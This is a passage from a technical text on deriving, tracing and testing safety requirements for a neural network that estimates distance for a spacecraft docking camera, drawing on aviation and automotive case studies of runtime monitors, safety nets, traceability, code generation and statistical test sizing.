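Accuracy is the wrong measure because it treats all errors alike. The docking network processes 6,000 images per docking. Suppose it is right on 99.9% of them over 1,000 dockings, which leaves 6,000 wrong estimates. If these are spread evenly, there are six per docking, and a single wrong estimate does no harm because the spacecraft moves only about 3 mm between images. But the same accuracy could also mean that all 6,000 wrong estimates occurred in one docking.

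The direction of the error also matters. If the network underestimates the distance, the spacecraft slows down early and wastes time, but if the network overestimates it, the spacecraft keeps closing when it should brake. An overestimate at 18 m leaves minutes to recover, but the same error at 3 m may not.

A useful requirement therefore limits the size and duration of the errors that matter. Suppose that the spacecraft can come 1 m closer than its planned stopping point before anything touches. The team might reserve half of this for small errors that persist, and allow any overestimate up to 50 cm. The other half is for larger errors that don't last. If the guidance software never commands more than 5 cm a second, the spacecraft takes 10 seconds to cover 50 cm, during which the camera takes 100 images. The draft requirement would be:

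*At any true distance below 5 m, the network shall not overestimate the distance by more than 50 cm in more than 100 of any 200 consecutive images.*

The phrase "of any 200" is needed because a limit on consecutive errors alone would allow errors on 100 images, a correct result on the next, and errors on 100 more. The requirement still lacks a rate, which has to come from the risk budget.

### York's lane-keeping study

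In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (2025), Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues worked through such a derivation at the University of York. Their example is a car that keeps itself centred in a highway lane at 31 m/s, using a network that finds the lane markings in camera images.

| Level | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Car | Stay within the safe part of the road, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
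| Perception system | Let an error above 0.66 m in the car's sideways position last at most 143 frames in a row (permitted chance of failure per hour: 4.7 × 10⁻⁹); extrapolate from old lane markings for 0.94 seconds at most |
| Machine-learning component | Limits on position error, on false and missed markings, and on how long they persist |
| Trained model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995, and a limit of 0.66 on the mean squared error of correct detections |

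Recall is the share of real markings that the network finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. Shahbeigi and colleagues wrote a template for component-level requirements, with slots for the operating context, the quantity measured, its limit, the number of frames, the probability of failure and the confidence. An ordinary requirement, such as that the detector must output lane positions whenever markings are visible, does not specify most of these. They also distinguish errors by their consequences, since missing a pedestrian on the pavement may be harmless while missing one in the car's path could be fatal.

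The study is a good model of how to lay out the chain, and because the steps are visible, a reader can find the weak ones. The most important step converts the limit on long runs of errors into an error rate per frame. Errors in successive frames tend to come together, so Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that the chance of error grows by a factor of 1.05 from frame to frame, and require the probability of failure over 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They obtain a maximum error rate of 0.027. They don't print the equation, but this one reproduces their figure:

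p¹⁴³ × 1.05^(0 + 1 + … + 142) < 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

If this is the equation they used, it is flawed because, with p at 0.027, the chance of error passes 1 at the 76th frame and keeps rising. Capping it at 1 would raise the permitted error rate to about 0.24, nine times as high. The growth factor is also an assumption, so the final number depends heavily on a guess about how errors cluster.

An error rate of 0.027 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.973, but the accuracy requirement is only 0.889. Shahbeigi and colleagues explain that they balanced the stricter figure against other safeguards in the car and against test results, but they don't show the calculation. A network that was always 0.8 m out would have a mean squared error of 0.64 and meet the limit on that measure, even though the perception system is not allowed to be out by more than 0.66 m for long.

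Two of their other ideas would transfer well to the docking camera. They require developers to fix any fault that makes the network fail every time on a particular input, even if its average performance is acceptable. They also apply the same performance requirements separately to parts of the operating conditions, such as sun and rain, and add parts until the whole range is covered. For the docking camera, this would stop good results in easy light from hiding bad ones in glare.

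### From a safety objective to an error rate per image

Pai, at NASA's Ames Research Center, gives a more complete derivation for a simpler case. The system uses a camera on a taxiing aircraft to detect "No Entry" signs and alerts the crew if the aircraft approaches one. The safety assessment allows the network and its supporting code to miss a sign in 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

The network examines 12 images of each sign, and the system confirms the sign if at least 6 of them contain a detection. A sign therefore goes unreported if the network misses it in 7 or more images. If each image has the same chance p of a miss, independently of the others, the probability of failure is:

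P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. Setting the failure probability equal to 0.0002 gives p ≈ 0.124. Pai rounds down to leave a margin and requires the network to miss the sign in at most 10% of images, which would bring the system's failure probability to about 0.00005, or one failure in 20,000 attempts.

However, it depends entirely on misses being independent, and misses in successive images of one sign are not. If dirt on the sign makes the network miss it in one image, the network will probably miss it in the next. In the extreme case, where the network detects the sign in either all 12 images or none, a 10% miss rate per image is also a 10% miss rate per sign, which is 500 times the limit.

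Pai acknowledges this but says the formula is for setting requirements, not verifying them. For verification, testers must use real, correlated sequences of images and check the limit per sign as well as the limit per image. This answer works only if they do both. A developer who only met the formula's 10% figure on a collection of unrelated images would have shown almost nothing about missed signs. Pai also leaves out false detections for now, and says this makes the requirements too optimistic.

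The docking team could make the same mistake. If its network were wrong on a tenth of images and the errors were independent, more than 100 wrong images in 200 would practically never happen. Glare that lasts for a minute would make that many errors common. The team should therefore count dangerous errors per docking and use the rate per image only as a guide during development.

### The docking camera's risk budget

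Without any check, the network itself may cause no more than 1 collision in 10,000 dockings. A laser rangefinder, which times a pulse of light to the satellite and back, can take on part of this burden by stopping the approach when its reading contradicts the network's. Assume the worst, that every dangerous error it misses causes a collision. Then:

P(collision) = P(dangerous error) × P(rangefinder misses it, given the error)

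If the rangefinder catches 99% of dangerous errors, the network may make a dangerous error in 1 of every 100 dockings, because 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The table gives the network's allowed error rate for other catch rates.

| Dangerous errors caught | Dockings in which the network may err dangerously |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 10 |

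The draft requirement now allows the network to exceed the limit on overestimates in no more than 1 in 100 dockings. Demonstrating this takes far fewer tests than demonstrating 1 in 10,000, but the team must now also demonstrate the 99% figure for the independent check.

Claim 4 requires the 99% to hold for this network's errors, which a supplier's data sheet can't establish. Suppose that strong glare occurs in 2% of dockings, and that the rangefinder works in 60% of those and 99.8% of all others. It then works in 99% of dockings overall. Now suppose that half of the network's dangerous errors happen in glare. The rangefinder catches 60% of that half and 99.8% of the rest, or about 80% of the total. If the network errs dangerously in 1 docking in 100, about 1 docking in 500 ends in a collision, which is 20 times the limit, even though every figure on the data sheet is correct.

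Glare is the most obvious shared cause, but there are others. Both instruments might sit on a bracket that bends in the heat, or take their time from one faulty clock. The team may have calibrated both against the instrument that read 10 cm too long. Software can also create a shared cause. The rule that aborts any approach faster than 5 cm a second within 5 m has to use the rangefinder's distance. If it used the network's estimate, an estimate of 9 m at a true distance of 3 m would keep it from triggering, however fast the spacecraft was approaching.

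The Space and Missile Systems Center's *Tailoring for MIL-STD-882E Including SMC Safety Requirements* (2019) offers optional contract terms under which a design is unacceptable if a single failure, or a common cause that defeats several components, could produce a catastrophic mishap. For safety-critical command and control, a design is also unacceptable if two independent failures could defeat it, but acceptable if it would take three. A wrong estimate and a missed warning count as two failures, so if the docking contract includes these terms, the team needs another barrier, such as an operator who watches a separate camera and can stop the approach.

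The best evidence for the 99% figure would come from running both instruments together in the conditions where the network does worst and counting how often the rangefinder catches the network's actual errors. Testing the rangefinder alone, in good light against a flat white panel, would provide very little evidence.

### Runtime monitors

Claim 5 requires the spacecraft to recognise conditions for which nobody prepared the network. Dario and colleagues sort runtime monitors into three kinds by what they examine:

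- **Operating conditions.** The monitor compares readings from other sensors with the stated limits. For the docking camera, it could check the Sun angle. These monitors usually follow simple rules, so engineers can verify them as ordinary software.
- **Unfamiliar inputs.** The monitor compares each image with the training images before the network processes it, and rejects images that are too different.
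- **Model errors.** The monitor looks for signs of a mistake in the network's internal values or its output. A distance that jumps by 2 m in a tenth of a second would be such a sign.

To compare them, Dario and colleagues trained a small network to find runways and tested it on 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 runways it had not seen. It made an error on 20.2% of the images. Their first monitor checked the aircraft's position and tilt. The second measured four properties of each image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and rejected extreme values. The third compared values inside the network with those that had accompanied correct answers in training. The percentages below follow from their results:

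| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Correctly handled images rejected, as a share of all images | All images rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating conditions | 23% | 15.9% | 20.5% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 20% | 15.0% | 19.1% |
| Model errors | 20% | 6.6% | 10.6% |
| All three | 48% | 31.1% | 40.8% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, and each does catch errors that the others miss. But the last column shows that the combined benefit was modest. Together, the three monitors rejected 40.8% of the images and caught 48% of the errors, whereas rejecting the same share at random would have caught about 40.8%. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted, against 20.2% with no monitors. Only the model-error monitor did clearly better than chance on its own, catching about twice as many errors as random rejection would have.

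The monitor for unfamiliar inputs did much better when the researchers damaged the images on purpose. At the middle level of defocus blur, where the network failed on 42% of images, the monitor rejected every image. In the thickest fog, it caught 96% of the errors, but the network handled most of the images correctly and the monitor rejected nearly all of those too. It did poorly with a medium "frosted glass" blur, where the network failed on 39% of images and the monitor caught fewer than a sixth of these failures.

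These monitors were deliberately simple, and Dario and colleagues conclude that they still reduce availability too much for safety-critical use. Better ones surely exist or will be built, but a developer shouldn't enter a monitor in the risk budget at 99%, or even 90%, without measuring it on the network's own errors. Developers should be particularly cautious with the model-error monitor, because it relies on values from inside the network it checks.

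For the docking camera, an occasional false rejection does little harm, since the spacecraft can wait for the next image. Clusters of false rejections are more serious. A monitor that rejects every image at one Sun angle might prevent docking for a large part of each orbit, and operators would soon be tempted to switch it off. The team should therefore set a limit on false rejections as well as on missed errors.

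### Safety nets and ACAS X

A safety net, as the term is used here, relies on a list of the network's known mistakes instead of a monitor's estimates. Engineers developed the idea for ACAS X, which looks up the best advisory for each situation in a large precomputed table. Even a heavily reduced version for drones takes more than 2 GB, while a current flight management computer may have 512 MB of memory. A neural network can approximate the table in far less space, but it will get some entries wrong.

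*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes how to remove those errors, using the same simplified ACAS X systems:

1. Train small networks on every entry in the table. There is no need to hold any back, because the networks never have to deal with an entry they have not seen.
2. Run the networks on every entry and compare their advisories with the table's.
3. Store each entry that a network gets wrong, with the right answer, in a small lookup table.
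4. In flight, round the situation to the nearest entry, use the stored answer if there is one, and otherwise use the network.

The networks were right on 99.65% of entries for the horizontal system and 97.77% for the vertical one. Including their lookup tables, the complete systems took up 4.76 MiB and 222.83 MiB, and both answered in well under a millisecond. The complete systems are right on every entry because the developers checked them all, which is a much stronger result than any test on a sample could give.

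The guarantee covers only the points in the table. Real aircraft are nearly always between them, and rounding to the nearest point can give a different advisory from the one the original system would have calculated by interpolation. An earlier version of the idea proved agreement over continuous regions, but only for a smaller part of the problem. The tested systems are also much simpler than ACAS X. The horizontal one, for example, assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet a second.

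The limit is more basic for a vision network because nobody has a table of right answers for every possible image. Even the images in GE Aerospace's runway study, with only 128 grey values each, have too many possible versions for any computer to list.

### Could the check replace the network?

If a check is good enough to guarantee safety, a sceptic may ask why the spacecraft needs the network at all. The objection holds for the safety net as tested, because a plain list of the correct advisories would take less memory than the safety net. The horizontal system has about 2.2 million entries and the vertical one about 36.5 million. Because the system rounds to the nearest entry, the list needs only one advisory for each. At one byte per entry, it would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than half the size of the horizontal safety net and less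 than a sixth of the vertical one. It would also be right on every entry, with no network to certify. More efficient storage could shrink the vertical safety net to an estimated 20 MiB, but packing two advisories into each byte would shrink the vertical list to about 17 MiB. A network may still save space for the full ACAS X, whose tables would be far larger, but nobody has shown this with a safety net at that scale.

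The objection is only partly right for the docking camera, because a check usually has an easier job than the component it checks. The rangefinder only has to detect that the satellite is dangerously close, and it can stop the approach whenever there is doubt. But a spacecraft whose check stopped every approach would never dock, so the network has to be right often enough for the mission to succeed. The network may also have information that the rangefinder lacks. A laser measures the distance to whatever it hits, which could be an antenna or a solar panel, while a network can learn to estimate the distance to the docking port.

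A rangefinder that gave a dangerously wrong distance in 1 docking in 100 could not steer the spacecraft within the limit alone, and neither could the network. Together they could, if their failures were independent. Dario and colleagues note that many vision tasks have no such second source, because there is no straightforward alternative to a neural network for interpreting the image. Without a second source, the limit is much harder for a developer to meet.

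The docking team should still ask the sceptic's question of its own design before it collects any images. If the rangefinder can accurately measure the distance to the right part of the satellite from 20 m to 2 m in all the stated conditions, the team should drop the network and steer the spacecraft by the rangefinder. MIL-STD-882E ranks removing a source of error through design above guarding against it. If the team keeps the network, it should record what the network does that the rangefinder cannot.

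## Tracing requirements through data, training and the flight computer

The docking camera now has a testable requirement that limits how long and how often the network may overestimate the distance by more than 50 cm at distances below 5 m. In ordinary software, a programmer would write code to meet the requirement and note the requirement's number beside it. For the network, the team needs a longer chain of links, from the requirement through the images and the training run to the files on the flight computer.

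*Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) proposes that a network's equivalent of low-level requirements is whatever a training program needs to produce the weights. This includes the labelled images, the architecture and the "learning configuration", which consists of the measure of error, the settings, the random seed, and the software and hardware versions. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) similarly proposes that developers track requirements, data, software, training and test results together.

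### The items in the chain

| Item | What identifies it | What its links record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety requirement | Number and revision | The hazard behind it and its share of the risk |
| Data requirement | Number and revision | The safety requirement it supports, and the reason |
| Dataset version and labels | Checksum of a list of all image and label files, each with its own checksum | The data requirements each image meets; the instrument that measured its label |
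| Training run | Run number, script version, settings, random seed, software and hardware versions | The dataset version, the starting weights and the previous run |
| Weights | Checksum | The training run |
| Converted model | Checksum, version of the conversion tool | The weights, and any changes somebody made by hand |
| Compiled program | Checksum, source version, compiler and its options | The converted model and the processor |
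| Test result | Number, date, version of the scoring script | The program, the weights, the test images and the safety requirement |

Reviewers should be able to trace each requirement to the images collected for it, the networks trained on those images, and the test results. They should also be able to trace the weights on the flight computer back to the exact images and labels that produced them, and to the reason for including each image. The test images need the same records as the training images, because a test result depends on the test labels as much as on the network.

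Links between requirements and data are useless if they are too general. Every image in the dataset shows a satellite during an approach, so linking them all to "the network shall estimate distance" doesn't justify including any particular image. Aravantinos and Diehl propose breaking down the situations that the requirement covers and linking images to the parts of that breakdown instead. For the docking camera, the breakdown could divide approaches by distance, Sun angle, background and orientation. If too many images link to one part, that part is too broad, and if too few do, it may be too narrow. They don't define "too many" or "too few". They allow a team to refine the breakdown after seeing the data, because only the final records need to agree.

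Each training run also needs a link to the run before it. Engineers find a good network by trial and error, so often the only reason for a design decision is that the resulting network performed better than the previous one. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore want the team to record each version's score on a measure it has defined. They admit that a developer could hide the failed attempts and present the last one as the first. A script that logs every run as it starts would make this harder.

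### One requirement from top to bottom

Here is the chain for the docking requirement, with invented numbers:

1. Safety requirement SR-7 sets the limit on overestimates below 5 m.
2. The engineers expect glare to cause the worst errors. They write data requirement DR-31, which calls for at least 4,000 training images between 2 m and 5 m with the Sun within 30° of the camera's line of sight.
3. Dataset DS-14 has 200,000 images, of which 4,350 carry the tag DR-31.
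4. Training run TR-52 uses DS-14 and starts from random weights. Its log names TR-49 as the run it was meant to improve on.
5. The run produces the weights file W-52.
6. A conversion tool turns the architecture and W-52 into model M-52, in a format that does not depend on the training software.
7. A code generator and a compiler turn M-52 into program P-9 for the flight computer.
8. Test T-88 runs P-9 with W-52 on test set QS-3 and counts the dockings that exceed the limit in SR-7.

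Besides checking that the links exist, a reviewer should open 20 of the 4,350 images and check whether the Sun's position matches the tag. This takes a few minutes and may reveal more than the whole table of links.

Retraining may not reproduce W-52 exactly, even with the same random seed, so the team has to archive the weights as well as the training recipe.

### Following a labelling error

Suppose a technician finds after test T-88 that somebody knocked the distance meter on the image rig in early March. The meter then read 10 cm too long for two weeks, until its next calibration.

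From the calibration record, the team can trace 6,200 images, which the dataset lists place in versions DS-12, DS-13 and DS-14. The training logs list 21 runs on those versions, including TR-52, and would also show any later network that started from the weights of one of those runs. Without these records, the team would have to discard everything since March or guess what was affected.

What the error invalidates depends on how the team used the images:

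| Use of the wrong labels | Effect on the networks | Effect on the final test results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | The networks may have learned the error | Still valid, if the test labels are right |
| Choosing between networks | The team may have chosen the wrong one | Still valid, if the test labels are right |
| Final test | None | Invalid for every network tested on these images |

In the first row, the team might still be able to justify keeping the network if the test labels came from a second instrument, because T-88 then measured the network as trained, including whatever it learned from the bad labels. The team must still report the discrepancy and can no longer claim that the training labels were accurate.

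Wrong test labels are more dangerous because they can hide unacceptable errors. At a true distance of 3 m, the label would be 3.1 m. If the network estimated 3.55 m, the test would record an overestimate of 45 cm, which is allowed, when the true figure is 55 cm. But if the team saved the network's estimate for every image, it can correct the labels and recalculate the results without running the network again.

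### Whether the chain serves the purpose of traceability

The traceability chain shows which data produced the weights, but not which part of the network meets which requirement. A program could work out which images influenced a particular weight most, but a reviewer would learn nothing from such links. Aravantinos and Diehl rejected them in 2018 because nobody could interpret the role of a single neuron.

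Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, concluded that a trained model cannot meet the traceability objectives in DO-178C because people cannot map its weights to functions. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, partly on the grounds that traceability assumes the same input will always produce the same output. That reason is weak because a network with fixed weights and fixed arithmetic meets the assumption. A better reason is that the traceability chain can't reveal functions that nobody requested, which also limits clause 4.2.3 of SMC-S-012.

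A trace link does not show that code is correct, because a comment can name a requirement that the code below it fails to meet. Aravantinos and Diehl describe tracing as a practical substitute for a proper argument, and say that it at least makes people think about why each item is there. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that records of the data and training let engineers and auditors find the root cause of an anomaly and confirm that the delivered model came from a known dataset and training setup.

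Both answers are right, but for different purposes. The chain works well for testing, maintenance and judging the effects of a problem, but helps less with judging a proposed change. A developer has to get evidence on unwanted behaviour from other sources, mainly tests and the independent rangefinder.

Developers have little official guidance on how detailed the traceability chain must be. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes the links between a system's operating conditions and its networks as a key remaining challenge in using EASA's framework. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) found that the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway lacks explicit expectations for tracing AI. The docking team's customer will therefore have to write those expectations into the contract.

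### Keeping the same meaning on the flight computer

In the lower half of the chain, the network goes through several translations on its way to the flight computer, and any of them could alter its estimates. Valot, Fabre and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, the French aerospace research laboratory, proposed a way to control this risk in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025). Their approach fits EASA's guidance and the draft ED-324.

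Their method centres on a model description, which defines the network's layers, connections and weights and leaves out anything used only in training. They write the description in ONNX, an open format for exchanging networks, and generate the flight code from it. The installed network preserves the meaning of the trained one if it still meets every performance limit that the trained one met.

One way to ensure this would be to copy every rounding step in the training software, but that is expensive and works for only one version of the software. Valot and colleagues instead allow small differences and reserve part of each performance limit to cover them. For the error on a single input, the reasoning is simple:

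|installed − truth| ≤ |trained − truth| + |installed − trained|

Suppose the docking team shows that the installed network's estimates are always within 1 cm of the trained network's. Then whenever the installed network overestimates by more than 50 cm, the trained one overestimates by more than 49 cm. The team can therefore run most of its simulated dockings with the trained network on fast machines and count overestimates above 49 cm. If the trained network passes that stricter test, the installed one would pass the 50 cm test.

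The word "always" is difficult to justify. Valot and colleagues compared the two versions on their test samples and left a proof covering other inputs to future work. The docking team should at least include glare, deep shadow and both ends of the distance range in its comparison images.

A model description can specify the arithmetic in more or less detail:

- **Mathematics only.** The description gives formulas for ideal numbers.
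- **Number format.** It also specifies how the computer stores each number and what happens when a result doesn't fit. An 8-bit integer, for example, cannot go above 127.
- **Order of operations.** Rounding makes the order matter. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 from left to right, but 1 if the computer subtracts first.
- **Hardware.** It also specifies which registers and arithmetic units the processor uses, and how it rounds. The compiler affects all of these.

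Only the last level can guarantee identical results. ONNX does not meet even the second level, because it records number formats but does not define what happens when a result is out of range.

Valot and colleagues tested the method on a network that estimates a helicopter's weight, using 4,288 samples. Their tightest performance limit allowed the installed network to differ from the trained one by up to 0.008 on the network's output scale.

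| Number format | Largest difference from the trained network | Within 0.008 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit floating point, on a flight-type processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point with less precision (BF16) | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

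All but the first of these ran on an ordinary server. The limit of 0.008 looks too generous because its formula uses the trained network's bias, the average error after overestimates and underestimates cancel out (0.017 in size). The formula should use the average size of the errors, 0.053, because in the worst case every rounding error makes an existing error larger. This lowers the limit to about 0.003. The 32-bit version on the flight-type processor still passes easily, but the 16-bit floating-point version has almost no margin left.

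Rounding also directly affects the docking camera's output. Between 16 m and 20 m, neighbouring numbers in the BF16 format are 12.5 cm apart, far more than the spacecraft moves between images. In the more precise 16-bit format, they are 1.6 cm apart.

A year later, the same group set a stricter target in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026), requiring the installed network's output to match the trained network's bit for bit. They also replaced the exponential functions inside the network with simple upper and lower limits, which are quicker to compute and keep the intermediate values within known ranges. A team making this replacement should do so before the final training run, because changing a network's functions afterwards makes it a different network.

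Whichever target the docking team chooses, it should run the same images through the trained network, the converted model and the program on the flight computer, and compare the estimates at each stage. If only the last comparison fails, the fault is in the code generation, the compiler or the processor. These comparisons matter because Valot and colleagues always had to adjust the exported ONNX file before a code generator would accept it, and each adjustment could introduce an error.

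### Predictable code and its running time

The flight computer must finish each estimate before the next image arrives. Timing a few thousand runs does not prove that it always will. Engineers therefore calculate the worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long a program can take on a particular processor.

The ACETONE framework is designed to generate C code that suits this calculation. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues describe how it works in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (2026). ACETONE reads a description of a trained network, turns each layer into an object, and sorts the layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on. It then fills in a C template for each layer and joins the pieces into one function, with memory reserved in advance. The code follows the operations in the description, and its results differ from the training software's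 only by small numerical errors. In 2025, Valot and colleagues tested ACETONE's code for a small network that calculates aircraft loads. On a flight-type processor, its results differed from the trained network's by at most 0.0000007, and the limit was 0.015.

The computer does practically the same operations for every image, in loops whose length is known beforehand. This makes code coverage uninformative for a network, but it helps here because an analysis tool has few paths to consider. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues used a tool called OTAWA to calculate a bound on the processor cycles for each layer of an image network based on GoogLeNet. The bounds add up to 29 billion cycles, which would take 29 seconds at a billion cycles a second, but the docking camera has only a tenth of a second. The team must therefore settle the size of the network before training, since later tuning is unlikely to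 close such a large gap.

Running a network on several processor cores may speed it up less than a team would hope. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues extended ACETONE to divide a network's layers among cores, and used four cores in their main test. The calculated time fell by 46% and the measured time by 31% for the part of the network with parallel branches. Both fell by only 8% for the whole network, because two early layers account for 83% of the calculated total and each has to wait for the layer before it.

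A regulator could not yet accept these figures as a bound. OTAWA did not support the processor on which the researchers measured the code, so they calculated the bounds for a different one. They also used a margin to cover delays from cores competing for memory, rather than studying those delays in detail. One of their measurements shows why a calculated bound is necessary, because a layer that normally took about 500,000 cycles took far longer in one run out of ten.

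### The runway sign classifier

Dmitriev and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center, fitted a network into DO-178C without changing the standard, beginning at level D. In their workflow, training is a system-level activity, and the software team receives the trained network as a design from which it can write code. The network therefore replaces the low-level requirements. DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at level D, so the workflow avoids the tracing problem. This is a legitimate reading of the standard, but it does not make the network any more traceable.

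At level C those objectives do apply. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, in *Runway Sign Classifier*, took this next step with a system that finds and reads airport signs in camera images, and can warn the crew or brake the aircraft. It uses two networks and a safety monitor that compares them. The researchers made the networks as different as they could:

| | First network | Second network |
| --- | --- | --- |
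| Design | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one pass | Faster R-CNN, which proposes locations and then classifies them |
| Training software | MATLAB | Python |
| Images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |

Different people built the two networks. If their outputs differ on the type of sign or its position, the monitor marks the output as invalid. This arrangement lets the whole system count as level C with only level D assurance for each network.

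The team also linked its data to requirements as described above. The data requirements list three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. Each image is tagged with the requirements it meets, and a tool turns the tags into a table and a coverage chart. Covering each condition separately is easier than covering all 1,296 combinations.

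Level C adds 23 relevant objectives to those for level D. By their own analysis, the researchers met 14 directly, tested the network instead of the compiled program for another four, and relied on redundancy to justify the last five, including the objective that low-level requirements trace to high-level ones. So the most complete attempt to fit a network into DO-178C did not achieve traceability in the ordinary sense, and the researchers asked regulators to accept a second network instead.

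This is a reasonable trade if the networks rarely make the same mistake, but the study does not report how often they do. Using different simulators and programming languages makes a shared bug less likely, but it would not help if fog made a sign equally hard for both networks to read. The researchers also set the monitor's threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, rather than basing it on how wrong a sign's position can safely be. Two boxes of equal size pass the monitor even if one is shifted sideways by half its width.

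All the images came from simulators, and nobody tested the networks on flight hardware. The researchers left the most critical version, for aircraft that taxi by themselves, to future work. The rangefinder is a better complement to the docking team's network because it does not interpret images.

### What to redo after a change

The chain also helps a team decide which evidence survives a change. For the docking camera, the main cases are:

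| Change | Redo | Usually keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stricter accuracy limit, same network | Score the saved estimates against the new limit | Everything else |
| New or corrected training images, or just a new random seed | All tests of the network; the comparison on the flight computer; tests of the rangefinder and monitors against the network's errors | Code reviews and the time bound, if only the weights changed |
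| Different layers | All of the above, with new code reviews and a new time bound | Records of the images and labels |
| New number format, compiler or processor | The comparison and the time bound; the network's tests too if the differences exceed the reserved margin | Records of the data and training |
| New camera or lens | Data requirements, images, training and tests | Reviews of code that nobody changed |

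Teams that retrain the network can easily overlook the rangefinder. Its claimed 99% catch rate applies only to the earlier network's errors. A retrained network could make fewer dangerous errors overall but still raise the risk of collision if it makes more of them in glare, where the rangefinder may catch fewer.

How many of its records a team can keep after retraining depends partly on where it stores the weights. In the 2026 helicopter paper, Valot and colleagues store them as a parameter data item, which is DO-178C's term for a separate file that influences the program without changing its code. Retraining then leaves the records for the code unchanged. Dmitriev and colleagues had ruled this out in their 2022 paper because DO-178C requires developers to verify all program behaviour that results from such a file. That is practical for a small configuration table but not for a large network.

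The objection is a correct reading of the standard, so a team that keeps the weights in a separate file will need the regulator or customer to accept statistical tests in place of complete verification. It would need the same agreement if the weights were part of the code, because the behaviour would be just as hard to verify. The docking team should use a separate file because it at least lets them show that nothing else changed.

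Under EASA's approach, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report, the developer has to analyse the impact of a new processor or compiler even if the network itself stays the same, and earlier certification does not carry over automatically. The reserved margin makes this analysis much less work. If the new program's estimates stay within 1 cm of the trained network's, the 49 cm test remains valid.

Aravantinos and Diehl assumed a fixed dataset and left open how to trace data that keeps arriving. The docking team will face this problem after its first mission, when it will have real images of the satellite and good reason to train on them. Each new batch will need labels and a recorded reason for adding it. The team should label the images without using the rangefinder, for example by reconstructing the approach from the spacecraft's recorded motion and its known position at contact. The rangefinder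 measured the distance throughout the approach, but a network trained on those measurements would learn the rangefinder's errors, and the two would then tend to be wrong together.

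## Testing the network and working out what the tests prove

The docking network may make a dangerous overestimate in at most 1 docking in 100, provided that the rangefinder catches 99% of those errors. Suppose the team freezes the network, simulates 100 approaches and sees no dangerous error. This isn't enough to show that the network meets the limit, because a network that errs in 1 approach in 50, twice the permitted rate, would have about a 13% chance of getting the same result.

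### How many clean approaches are enough

Let p be the network's true chance of a dangerous error in one approach. If the approaches are independent, the chance of seeing no error in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, because any worse network would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

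The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the upper limit is about 3/n. If the team has seen one error, it replaces (1 − p)ⁿ with the chance of at most one error, which is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The exact formulas give these counts:

| Limit to demonstrate | Approaches needed with no error | Approaches needed with one error |
| --- | --- | --- |
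| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

The team has to choose a column before testing starts. If it plans for 299 approaches, sees one error and then extends the test to 473, a network with an error rate of exactly 1 in 100 has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

The zero-error test also often rejects networks that meet the requirement. A network that errs on 1 approach in 200 has half the permitted error rate, yet it would pass the 299-approach test only 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a network needs a true error rate of about 1 in 2,800. A longer test that allows a few errors is less likely to reject a network that meets the requirement.

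All of this applies only to approaches like the ones in the test. Suppose the network errs in 1 of every 10 dockings with strong glare and never errs otherwise. Its overall error rate is 1 in 500 if glare occurs in 2% of dockings, and 1 in 50 if glare occurs in 20%. The team should therefore draw its test approaches at random from the conditions it expects in orbit.

### Why 6,000 images are not 6,000 trials

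Approaches are a better unit to count than images, because successive images show nearly the same scene and their errors tend to occur together. Counting images would treat one clean approach as 6,000 successes and give an unjustified upper limit of 1 error in 2,000 images.

Statisticians allow for this with ρ, the correlation between errors on two images from the same approach. For estimating an error rate, m such images are equivalent to about m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, the 6,000 images are equivalent to about 10, and doubling the camera's frame rate would barely increase that number. The safety requirement limits errors per docking anyway, so each approach counts as one trial. A single approach without errors supports an upper limit of 95% on the probability of an error per docking, which is too high to be useful.

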